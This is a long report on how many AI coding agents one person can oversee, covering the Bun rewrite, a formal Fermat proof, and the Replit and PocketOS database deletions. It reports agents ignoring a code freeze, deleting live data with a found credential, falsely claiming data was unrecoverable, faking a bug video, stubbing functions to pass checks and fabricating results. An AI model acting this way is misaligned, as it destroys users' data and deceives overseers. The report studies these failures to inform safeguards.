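Osmani observes that a person can supervise more agents than they can understand. The code gets merged, but the developer's understanding of the program falls further behind with each added agent. Ronacher had heard from people who no longer knew what was in their own codebase. According to a summary published alongside Duthu's account, a new engineer at Mergify made himself a daily quiz about the code he was contributing to and scored three out of ten.

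Fleet research offers little guidance on this problem. A Wing pilot can forget a delivery once the drone has landed, but every change a developer merges becomes part of the program that the next task builds on. A gap in the developer's understanding may therefore cause no visible harm until something breaks months later.

In June, Ronacher (2026) described systems that keep giving an agent more work after it has declared itself finished. In *The Coming Loop*, he reported little success with them for code he cares about. He is unwilling to give up understanding his software, and wants to be able to explain it to another person without first asking an AI model what it does.

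Others have decided they don't need to read the code. Steve Yegge writes in *Vibe Maintainer* that he merges about 88% of the changes contributors send to two open-source projects, although he has never seen the source code of either. Bronsdon (2026) writes in *My Robot Army* that he has stopped reading code too. His agents collect evidence that a change works, another model checks the evidence, and he deals with the exceptions. He would still have people read code whose failure could threaten lives or critical infrastructure.

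Luu's method depends on evidence that an agent can't make up. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking an older OpenAI model to find the change that had introduced a bug and to prove it with a video. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu repeated the steps by hand, he found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. Another model might have accepted the video. The agent's next answer was correct, and Luu still found that it saved him a lot of time.

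Whether developers can reasonably merge unread code depends mostly on who would be harmed if it failed. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) distinguishes a solo developer with no users from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. The solo developer can throw a broken program away, but the team's customers may depend on behaviour that nobody has written down.

### Working habits, and where fleets already use them

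Although these developers disagree about numbers, many recommend similar habits. The most common is to keep agents' work in separate folders and sort tasks by how much thought they need. Osmani gives isolated tasks to agents in the background and keeps strange bugs and design decisions for himself. *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions* (Martinelli, 2026) reports advice from Adam Tornhill, who allows himself one task that needs his judgment and checks the other agents during breaks. Keeping machines out of each other's way is ordinary fleet practice, but sorting jobs by how much judgment they need is newer, since one drone delivery requires about as much judgment from a pilot as another.

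Many developers also write detailed instructions before an agent starts. Tornhill estimates that running five agents in parallel gives a developer about 50 tasks, because every requirement involves smaller decisions, such as what the program should do when a list is empty or a customer is blocked. An agent that reaches such a decision either interrupts the developer or guesses. Martinelli, who promotes his own method for writing specifications, recommends making most of these decisions in advance.

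The FleetScape pilot who placed his waypoints before take-off did something similar. Willison found that planning also makes code easier to review. But some questions become clear only once a first version exists. According to Willison, Steinberger tried specifying everything in advance and abandoned the approach.

Limiting unfinished work is the software equivalent of Wing's pause command. Osmani recommends running only as many agents as one can properly review, which for most people is a low single-digit number. Drone operators don't need a personal rule like this because they eventually run out of drones, but a developer can add another agent by writing a sentence. Snijder noticed that each new agent felt like a gain when he started it, but the drawbacks appeared about an hour later. A limit set beforehand, as his was, is probably easier to keep than one the developer reconsiders with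 every new task.

Reviewing several results in one sitting is mostly new, because a robotaxi at a dark junction needs its answer within seconds, while finished code can wait for hours without harm. Osmani finds it easier to review four agents' work together than to return to each separately. McKenzie tells agents that make quick fixes to combine them every few hours, because many small pull requests create extra work. Batching conflicts with keeping unfinished work low, since changes that wait too long become harder to merge. It also suits finished work better than questions, because an agent waiting for an answer may be unable to continue.

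Osmani finally advises developers to watch the quality of their reviews and to treat falling confidence in them as a sign that they have reached their limit for that session. He also suggests starting with one fewer agent than feels right. Waymo can route a question to another assistant when one is busy, but a developer working alone has nobody to take over. A tired developer can stop assigning new tasks and leave finished work unmerged until morning.

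## One engineer with dozens of agents: large rewrites and computer-checked proofs

Most developers who write about their own agents can supervise only a handful at once, because someone has to judge every result. A few large projects in 2026 used far more by leaving most of the judging to a computer. In May, for example, the engineer Jarred Sumner ran up to 64 agents at once on a single program.

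The program was Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. In Zig, programmers must release memory themselves when a program no longer needs it, and Bun kept leaking memory or crashing because somebody had forgotten to release it or had released it twice. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes.

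Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The AI bill was around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, so he has a conflict of interest.

### How Sumner divided the work

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and wrote this up in a second document. Sumner read both documents himself and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

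Each file went through the same loop. One agent translated it, two others reviewed the translation for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. When all 64 agents were working on compiler errors, 32 of them were reviewers.

The first attempt at full scale went wrong after about two minutes. The agents shared one folder, and some ran git commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes, including other agents' changes. A separate worktree for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four worktrees.

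He supervised the loops rather than 64 separate conversations. There were about 50 loops over the 11 days, with at most four at a time. When he found a fault, he usually changed the loop's instructions and left the agents to correct the code. He was supervising 64 agents but had only about four processes to keep in mind, roughly the number of agents that Osmani can manage.

One of Sumner's corrections shows why this was efficient. Like Wing's pause command, a single instruction dealt with the whole fleet. He had asked the agents to get every part of the program to compile, and some of them replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

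### What the compiler and the tests checked

The compiler found about 16,000 errors in the translated code and reported the location of each, which gave the agents a task list. But code can compile and still do the wrong thing, so the next check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could run on the new version too. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons.

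In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. Before merging, he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running, and he reports that the agents had not deleted or skipped any. Without that check, an agent could have hidden a failure by removing the test.

Each check caught faults that another had missed, and each let some through.

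| Check | What it caught | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | About 16,000 errors | Functions that agents had emptied so that they would compile |
| Review by other agents | Code that would have released the same memory twice | A temporary value that nobody replaced |
| Bun's tests | Faults that made 972 test files fail | A step that is missing from the released program |

The merged change added just over a million lines. At 20 to 40 lines a minute, the reading speed that Long and colleagues cite, one person would need 420 to 840 hours to read it all. Sumner read a good deal of the code next to the Zig original, but he spent much of his effort watching the agents' output for problems and checking that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions.

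### What broke afterwards

By July, people had found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. Sumner's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, a line that tested a condition also added a file to a list. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust runs the equivalent only in the version developers use for debugging. In the released version, the file never reached the list, and some developers' web pages stopped updating properly.

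Another regression came from an agent that set the size of a storage block to 64 as a placeholder for 2,048 and left a comment that it would be replaced in a later phase. It never was. The placeholder got past two reviewing agents and the whole test suite, and real projects then ran into the lower limit.

These are only the faults people noticed, but the rewrite seems to have been a clear improvement. It fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. Claude Code has run on the rewrite since 17 June, and Willison found an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's account. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch.

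The 11 days and the $165,000 cover only the work up to the merge. Eight weeks later, the new Bun was still available only as a preview. By then it had gone through 11 rounds of AI security review, and a program had been feeding its parsers unusual input around the clock. That led to about 15 further fixes, each of which a person reviewed.

Building a new program with agents seems to take far more human time than translating an existing one. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that three engineers built from scratch by directing agents. After five months it had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. Bun's merged change was roughly the same size, but OpenAI's product took about 40 times as much engineer time. This is partly because OpenAI's engineers used older models. They also had to decide what their product should do, whereas Sumner's agents had a working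 program to imitate and tests that defined success.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematical proofs can be checked much more strictly than a test suite checks code. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, a reviewer found a serious gap two months into the checking, and the corrected version appeared in 1995. Mathematicians can avoid depending on human reviewers by writing a proof in a language such as Lean, so that software can verify every step down to the basic axioms of mathematics (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*).

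Writing a formal proof is normally slow, because it has to spell out everything a human reader would take for granted. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote one for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed them, occasionally told them what to prioritise, such as finishing one major theorem soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

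The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of statements to prove. An agent can split a hard statement into easier ones and prove that together they imply it. Other agents look up statements that are ready and work on them.

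A proof in this system can use other statements before they have been proved, so many agents can work at once in separate files. The final theorem used 29,511 smaller ones. In ordinary software, two changes that each work can still cause problems when combined, but here the proofs fit together once each is complete, provided that none depends on itself, directly or through other proofs.

The agents also wrote the intermediate statements, and some of those were false. A false statement has no valid proof, so such a mistake wastes time but doesn't make the final theorem wrong. To limit the waste, other agents usually checked a statement before any agent tried to prove it, but on the last morning a reviewing agent approved a false one. Anthropic reports that a second agent found the counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. These AI reviewers were fallible, as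 Sumner's were, but the proofs still had to pass Lean's check.

### What people still have to confirm

A proof checker guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. If the statement had covered only n = 4, a case that Fermat proved, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of a much weaker result. The statement of the full theorem is one line that a person can read and understand. Anthropic also used a program called a comparator to confirm that this line matched the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

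Someone also has to confirm that the proof has no hidden assumptions. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which is useful during drafting but would invalidate a finished proof. The Fermat proof contains no such gaps and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Prove2Me marked a statement "Proved" after checking it separately from the others, so it could in principle have accepted two statements whose proofs relied on each other. When a staff member asked whether the theorem was finished, an agent replied that an independent recheck was still to come, which meant rebuilding everything from source and checking that no argument was circular. The reply is a good example of an honest report on incomplete work, though Anthropic chose which excerpts to publish, largely with Claude's help.

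Outsiders could repeat the check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the proof and ran the comparator himself. Compiling it on a 96-core machine took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, but he didn't have to read the 13 million lines.

The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 made a short, bogus proof of the same theorem appear valid. The bug gives little reason to doubt Claude's proof, which follows a published argument and passed two external checkers. The risk is greater for new results, because agents that try thousands of ways to satisfy a checker might stumble on such a bug when no one expects a flaw.

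Some statements are also much harder to read than Fermat's. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra whose human proof fills thousands of pages, lists every such group, including 26 that belong to no infinite family. To confirm that a formal version states the intended theorem, an expert has to check the definitions of all these groups. That is far more work than reading one line about whole numbers, but still a tiny part of the work of checking the proof.

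A valid proof may also be of little use to human readers. Most of the Fermat code is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Buzzard's own project will continue, partly because he promised a document that helps people explore the modern proof. Bun's developers have a more immediate need to understand their code, since they will have to keep changing it. Sumner had the agents keep the Rust version very close to the Zig one so that anyone who knew the old code could follow the new code.

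### A thousand agents without a researcher

The Fermat project soon needed even less direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them. One agent led, the other 999 helped, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

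Anthropic gave the agents 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions used in them, and 47 results that the earlier agents had already proved. Much of the planning was done before they began, so the experiment doesn't show that 1,000 agents could manage an unfamiliar problem as well.

Computing resources had replaced human attention as the limit on the number of agents. When all the agents shared one machine, the limit was about 100, and more than half of the runs of that size had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine.

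### When one person can direct so many

In these projects, unlike in ordinary parallel coding, a compiler, test suite or proof checker accepts or rejects most of the work, and an agent's confident summary cannot change the result. The pieces also serve one goal, so the supervisor has one main question to answer, such as whether the new Bun behaves like the old one. Duthu's thirty small chores had no common goal, so even if all of them had passed their tests, somebody would still have had to decide whether each change was worth having.

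A common goal doesn't help much without a good check. If Sumner had relied on the compiler alone, his agents could have finished early by emptying every difficult function. The tests prevented this, but only where they existed, because an empty function would fail them. For a new feature, an agent often writes both the code and its tests, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, so even a test suite written by people can leave out a lot.

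Another weakness of tests is that they check only the result, not how the agent got it. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs on programming, computer-use and science tasks. In one run, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. In another run that passed, the agent had made up a result instead of computing it.

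Reading the record of a run afterwards is a poor substitute for a strict check. Rahman and colleagues asked six AI models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and the best of them succeeded in 26.8% of the software tasks and 32.3% of the computer-use tasks. Sumner's reviewing agents had an easier job, because each judged a small change and could compare it with the original code. These rates therefore don't apply directly to Bun, but they suggest that adding AI reviewers doesn't replace tests.

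The study also found that frequent feedback helps agents recover from mistakes. Coding agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and failing tests exposed them. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their mistakes but got less feedback and tended to stay stuck. An automated check therefore replaces the final review and also lets agents fix many of the problems that would otherwise reach the supervisor as requests for help.

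None of these checks would have prevented the experiment's deletion. Preventing such a loss requires limits on what an agent can access while it works. Each of the 1,000 agents in Martin's experiment worked in its own sandbox with no internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it was carried out.

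## Replit's deleted database: agents that act before anyone can step in

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, the community for software businesses that he founded. He was using Replit, a platform where customers describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it. The agent had no sandbox to contain its mistakes, and on the ninth day Lemkin discovered that it had deleted the app's live database.

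### What the agent did and what it claimed

The database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's account. Lemkin had declared a freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent kept changing code. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that erased the live data.

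When Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. The setup explains more. The app used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so his warnings were only text that the agent was supposed to follow.

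The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. But Replit's rollback feature worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Replit's documentation already described the feature, as The Stack points out, but the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on backups and may have guessed. If Lemkin had believed this false report of failure, he might have given up on data that still existed. He later told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the claim if he had known what he had since learned.

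Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July. The company began giving apps separate development and live databases. Masad also promised a refund, a postmortem and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making them, according to NDTV. SaaStr considers the separate databases the most important change and doubts that a planning mode is a real freeze.

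According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database directly. But when a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. A careless deletion in development can therefore still delete customers' data, though only after a person chooses to publish.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

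Separate environments did not protect PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging (testing) environment when it ran into a mismatched login credential. Crane, the company's founder, recounts what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

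The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full access to the company's account at Railway, which hosted its data. In nine seconds, a single request to Railway deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

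Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The newest backup available to him was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

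Writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the company eventually recovered everything. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

Written rules did not stop either agent. PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and it afterwards listed the rules it had broken. The incidents differed mainly in how the agents reached the live data. Lemkin's agent had access by default, whereas PocketOS's used a credential nobody had meant to give it.

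Crane blames Railway for tokens that customers could not restrict. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's setup didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS stored a token without knowing what it could do.

### Less time than a person needs

Each incident involved one agent, so neither happened because someone was supervising too many. They show how little time even an undistracted person may have. A supervisor can prevent harm only if

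time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to damage

Suppose a supervisor needs 15 seconds to understand what an agent is doing and 5 seconds to stop it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a supervisor who noticed it immediately would have been too late.

When an agent does damage more slowly, a person has some time to step in and limit it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that no longer exists, so the figures are useful mainly as an example. If the agent deleted files at a steady rate, a developer who was watching and stopped it after 20 seconds would have lost about 9,400 files, or 19% of the total.

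Now suppose the same person supervises several agents and looks at each in turn for 20 seconds. If one agent starts a deletion while they are looking at another, they notice it only when they come back to the first.

| Agents | Longest wait before the supervisor looks | Chance of stopping the deletion before it finishes | Average share of files lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 100% | 19% |
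| 4 | 60 seconds | 100% | 41% |
| 10 | 180 seconds | 52% | 75% |
| 20 | 380 seconds | 26% | 88% |

With ten agents, the supervisor has a 10% chance of already looking at the right one. Otherwise the wait is anywhere between 0 and 180 seconds, and it has to be under 83 seconds to leave 20 seconds for understanding and acting. The chance of stopping the deletion in time is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 83/180, or about 52%. The supervisor is no slower at understanding or stopping an agent than before, so the chance is lower only because noticing the problem takes longer.

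These assumptions are generous, because hardly anyone checks agents so steadily. When Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators overlooked a problem, it went unattended for over four minutes on average, long enough for this deletion to finish twice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists failures to expect when many agents interact, including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

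An alert could help a person notice a problem sooner, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, because understanding the problem and acting on it would still have taken too long. Requiring approval before each action removes the need to react faster than the agent, provided that the person reads the request.

### How often agents take unsafe actions

News reports show that agents sometimes destroy data, but not how often. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. We can't calculate a rate from these cases because nobody knows how many runs caused no harm. Cyera also sells products that address the problem.

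The study of 2,518 agent runs by Rahman and colleagues is a better source. They also checked the runs for unsafe actions and found 65, most of them serious destructive operations on files, data or databases. If each occurred in a different run, 2.6% of runs contained an unsafe action.

None of the 65 actions was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases, so a supervisor who skimmed the agents' messages for signs of doubt would have had no warning of about 63 of the actions. Simple alarms would not have helped much either, because a search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of them.

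Many of them happened late in long runs, when the agent deleted files or freed other resources so it could continue. One agent deleted the installed packages its environment depended on. Another shut down the process recording its own session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

The 2.6% is a rough figure and may not hold for ordinary work. A keyword search selected the actions to examine, so the audit could have missed others. AI judges then classified the selected actions and disagreed more about safety than about other questions. The runs also came from benchmarks, where a deleted package usually harms nobody. But an agent that deletes things in a test without mentioning a risk could well do the same with a real customer's data.

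### What remains after an agent stops

A car that pulls over has usually reached a safe stop, but an agent stopped partway through a task leaves its changes in place. Suppose an agent is splitting the name column in a customer database into first and last names. It has to create the new columns, copy the names into them and then delete the old column. If someone stops it after it has copied 60% of the names, and the app already reads the new columns, the other 40% of customers appear to have no name. While the app is failing, the supervisor has to work out whether to finish the change or undo it.

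Many databases let a developer group such steps into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Stopping halfway is then safe, but only for changes inside that database. A transaction cannot take back an email that a customer has read or an order that another company has shipped.

Stopping the agent also does not cancel a request it has already sent. PocketOS's database would probably have been deleted even if Crane had closed the agent's window a second after it contacted Railway. Typing an instruction to stop is even less reliable. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands.

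Supervisors cannot count on agents to stop themselves either. In 72.6% of the runs where Rahman and colleagues identified a first mistake, the agent went on to take new actions or declare the task finished. In 38.5%, it never noticed the mistake. Abdelwahab observes that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going and may make things worse.

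### Safeguards that don't depend on reaction time

If people cannot react fast enough, the system has to keep the agent away from anything valuable or make its actions reversible. Giving the agent an isolated copy of the data keeps it away from the original, but the isolation can fail. The agent in the Reddit post was rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which are links to folders elsewhere. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the links as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project. It also damaged the project's git records, so the developer could not use them to recover earlier versions.

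An agent can also mistake the live system for a copy. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 made this mistake with a database in July 2026 and that backups saved only part of the data.

Limited permissions make such confusion less dangerous. An agent that mistakes the live database for the test one can't harm it if the agent's credentials open only the test database. But the limits have to cover every credential the agent can find, including an old token in a forgotten file. Railway now offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's disk and reaches only the projects the user selects. Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because an agent can still use a permitted tool at the wrong moment.

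Delaying an action gives people more time to step in. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company already waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the customer had time to undo the deletion. Deletion requests from programs, including the agent's, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests.

The time to damage has risen from nine seconds to 48 hours, so Crane's ten-minute response would now be quick enough. Abdelwahab describes the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". This works well for deletions, which are seldom urgent, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion within two days.

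If all of this fails, the developer needs a backup that the agent could not delete. Replit now keeps a continuous history of each live database, and by default a user can restore it to any second in the past seven days. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, uses copy-on-write, in which a new copy shares the original's stored data and only the parts that later change take up extra space. Copies are therefore quick to make and small enough to create routinely.

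Restoring a backup discards legitimate changes made after the restore point. A user who discovers the damage on the eighth day is also outside Replit's default window for restoring. Restoring a backup also leaves other companies' systems unchanged. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers vanished from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clean up.

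### Adding an agent takes one command

The number of agents that could cause such damage can grow very quickly, because a developer can add another coding agent with one command and nothing about that command prompts anyone to ask whether the supervision is adequate. Adding a Waymo robotaxi is slow and expensive. Someone has to build and insure the car, the company needs permission to operate where it will drive, and assistants have to be available to help it. These steps give Waymo and its regulators repeated chances to ask whether the supervision is adequate. Regulators can also take permission away, as California did on its freeways.

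Agents can also start more agents, which increases the number one person has to supervise without anyone deciding that it should grow. If a developer starts four agents and each starts five subagents, 24 agents are at work, but a display that lists the developer's own sessions may show only four. If the subagents inherit their parents' access, six times as many agents can reach the live data. Reid and colleagues include populations of agents that replicate among the concerns that motivate their report.

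The law currently adds few obstacles. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the European Union's AI Act but are not necessarily "high-risk", the category to which most of the Act's obligations apply. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Because the categories depend largely on what a system is for, starting a twentieth copy of an agent for the same job presumably doesn't change how the Act classifies it.

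Agents also have an advantage over cars, because a developer can let an agent try a risky change on a copy of a database and inspect the result before any customer is affected. Waymo can rehearse in simulation too, but it cannot undo a collision, whereas Lemkin and Crane both got their data back. In both cases, the platform then made the same accident harder to repeat for all its customers.

Organisations can also set their own limits on deploying agents. Agents cost money to run, so a spending limit restricts how many can work at once. A company can require a person to approve a separate credential for each agent that accesses a live system. The credential serves much the same purpose as a vehicle permit, even though starting the agent still takes only a second.

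Access rules are the stronger of these restraints. A budget limits only what agents spend, and the request that deleted PocketOS's database cost almost nothing. But someone has to set the rules in advance. Replit separated its databases and Railway began delaying deletions only after customers had lost access to their data. The eventual recovery came too late to help the people waiting at rental counters that Saturday.

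## How many agents one person can oversee

Access rules limit the damage an unattended agent can do, but someone still has to tell each agent what to do and judge the results. The number of agents one person can oversee therefore depends on how much of that person's time each task takes.

### The human time in each task

For a coding agent, the human time per task, h, has four parts:

h = specifying + answering requests + reviewing + expected repair

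Expected repair is the chance that a failure gets past review multiplied by the time it takes to fix later. If the reviewer misses a failure in one task out of 20, and each missed failure takes an hour to repair, expected repair is 3 minutes per task.

If T is the time the agent runs without the person, the fan-out formula becomes

span = (T + h) / h

The person's time also limits how many tasks the agents can finish. If each task takes h minutes of that time, the agents can complete at most 60 / h tasks an hour, no matter how many agents there are.

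The inputs in these three examples are illustrative, with times in minutes.

| | Original agents | Faster agents | Original agents with automated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's running time, T | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Specifying | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answering requests | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewing | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Expected repair | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Human time, h | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Span | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Most tasks per hour | 3 | 3 | 8.6 |

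Making the agents four times as fast halves the number one person can oversee, while the maximum output stays at three tasks an hour. Someone with a single agent would complete two tasks an hour instead of one, but someone who already runs three agents has no time left to use the extra speed. Each of the three agents would run for 10 minutes of every hour, receive attention for 20 and wait for the other 30.

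Longer runs increase the span. Anthropic found that Claude Code is working on its own for longer. If T rose to 160 minutes and h stayed at 20, the span would be 9, but the ceiling would still be three tasks an hour. Nine agents would finish no more tasks than three did before. The longer runs would be worthwhile if each task achieved more, though a larger change usually takes longer to review.

The automated checks raise both numbers by reducing h. In the example, tests replace most of the reading, the agent resolves some of its questions from error messages, and only one task in 60 contains a missed failure. The reduction in h is much larger for large rewrites and computer-checked proofs.

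All these figures assume that the person is busy every minute. If the person is busy only 70% of the time, the limit from the drone studies, the maximum falls to about two tasks an hour without the checks and six with them. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues seems to have been well past the 70% limit. With five or six agents running, the developer was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it, and compared this to coding full-time again.

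### Reviewing only some of the work

Reviewing takes 12 of the 20 minutes in the first example, so a busy supervisor may be tempted to review only a sample. Suppose 10% of tasks are false successes and the supervisor reviews a random 20% of all tasks, recognising every false success among them. Out of 100 tasks, ten are false successes. The supervisor catches two, on average, and eight pass unnoticed. In general,

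unnoticed false successes per 100 tasks = 100 × f × (1 − c × d)

where f is the share of tasks that are false successes, c is the share reviewed and d is the chance that the reviewer recognises a false success. The 10% is only an example, since measured rates vary widely with the work and the definition.

Assuming that a reviewer catches every false success in the sample is also optimistic. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 39% of the silent defects in code that had passed its tests. If a reviewer caught false successes at that rate, about nine of the ten would go unnoticed with a 20% sample.

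Reviewing a task saves time overall only if

f × d × L > r

where r is the review time and L is the extra time it takes to deal with a failure discovered later. With f at 10%, perfect detection and an L of one hour, a 12-minute review saves an average of 6 minutes, so it costs more time than it saves. It begins to pay for itself when a missed failure costs more than two hours. For a throwaway script, L may be close to zero. For a change to a payment system, it may be weeks, and some of the harm falls on customers, whose losses nobody can measure in developer hours.

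Random review is therefore an inefficient way to catch failures in low-stakes work. It is more useful for estimating how often the agents fail, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If ten of 100 tasks are false successes, a random sample of 20 will miss all of them about one time in ten, and the supervisor could easily conclude that the agents are reliable.

Choosing which tasks to review by risk works better when failures are concentrated in a recognisable kind of work. Suppose 20 of the 100 tasks involve payments or logins, and six of the ten false successes are among them. Reviewing those 20 leaves four unnoticed, while a random sample of 20 would leave about eight. If failures are spread evenly, choosing by risk catches no more than a random sample does, but it may still be better because failures in payments and logins do more harm. If the supervisor is wrong about where failures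 occur, choosing by risk can catch fewer than random sampling would.

The supervisor cannot use the agent's own report to decide which tasks are risky, because a false report of success looks like a true one. In OverclaimBench, a supervisor who checked only the reviews where the agent admitted a gap would have missed about four-fifths of the incomplete reviews. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent able to predict what a person won't inspect could choose plans or explanations that hide a problem.

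Safer criteria come from outside the agent's report, such as which files the agent changed, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether existing tests cover it. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people the actions that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or "low-confidence". Confidence is a useful criterion only if the estimate comes from something other than the agent's statement. Reviewing a few of the remaining tasks at random would show whether the criteria are missing anything.

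### Which question to answer first

When several agents need an answer at once, the order the person answers them in affects how long each one waits. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask*, give the example of two coding agents that pause at the same moment. One needs to know which time zone to use for daily sales figures. The other is writing an online checkout and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

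In one mathematical model, an agent that lacks information can search existing records, ask the person or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Searching avoids interrupting the person, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and that a search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. The chance that the next search succeeds falls to about 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

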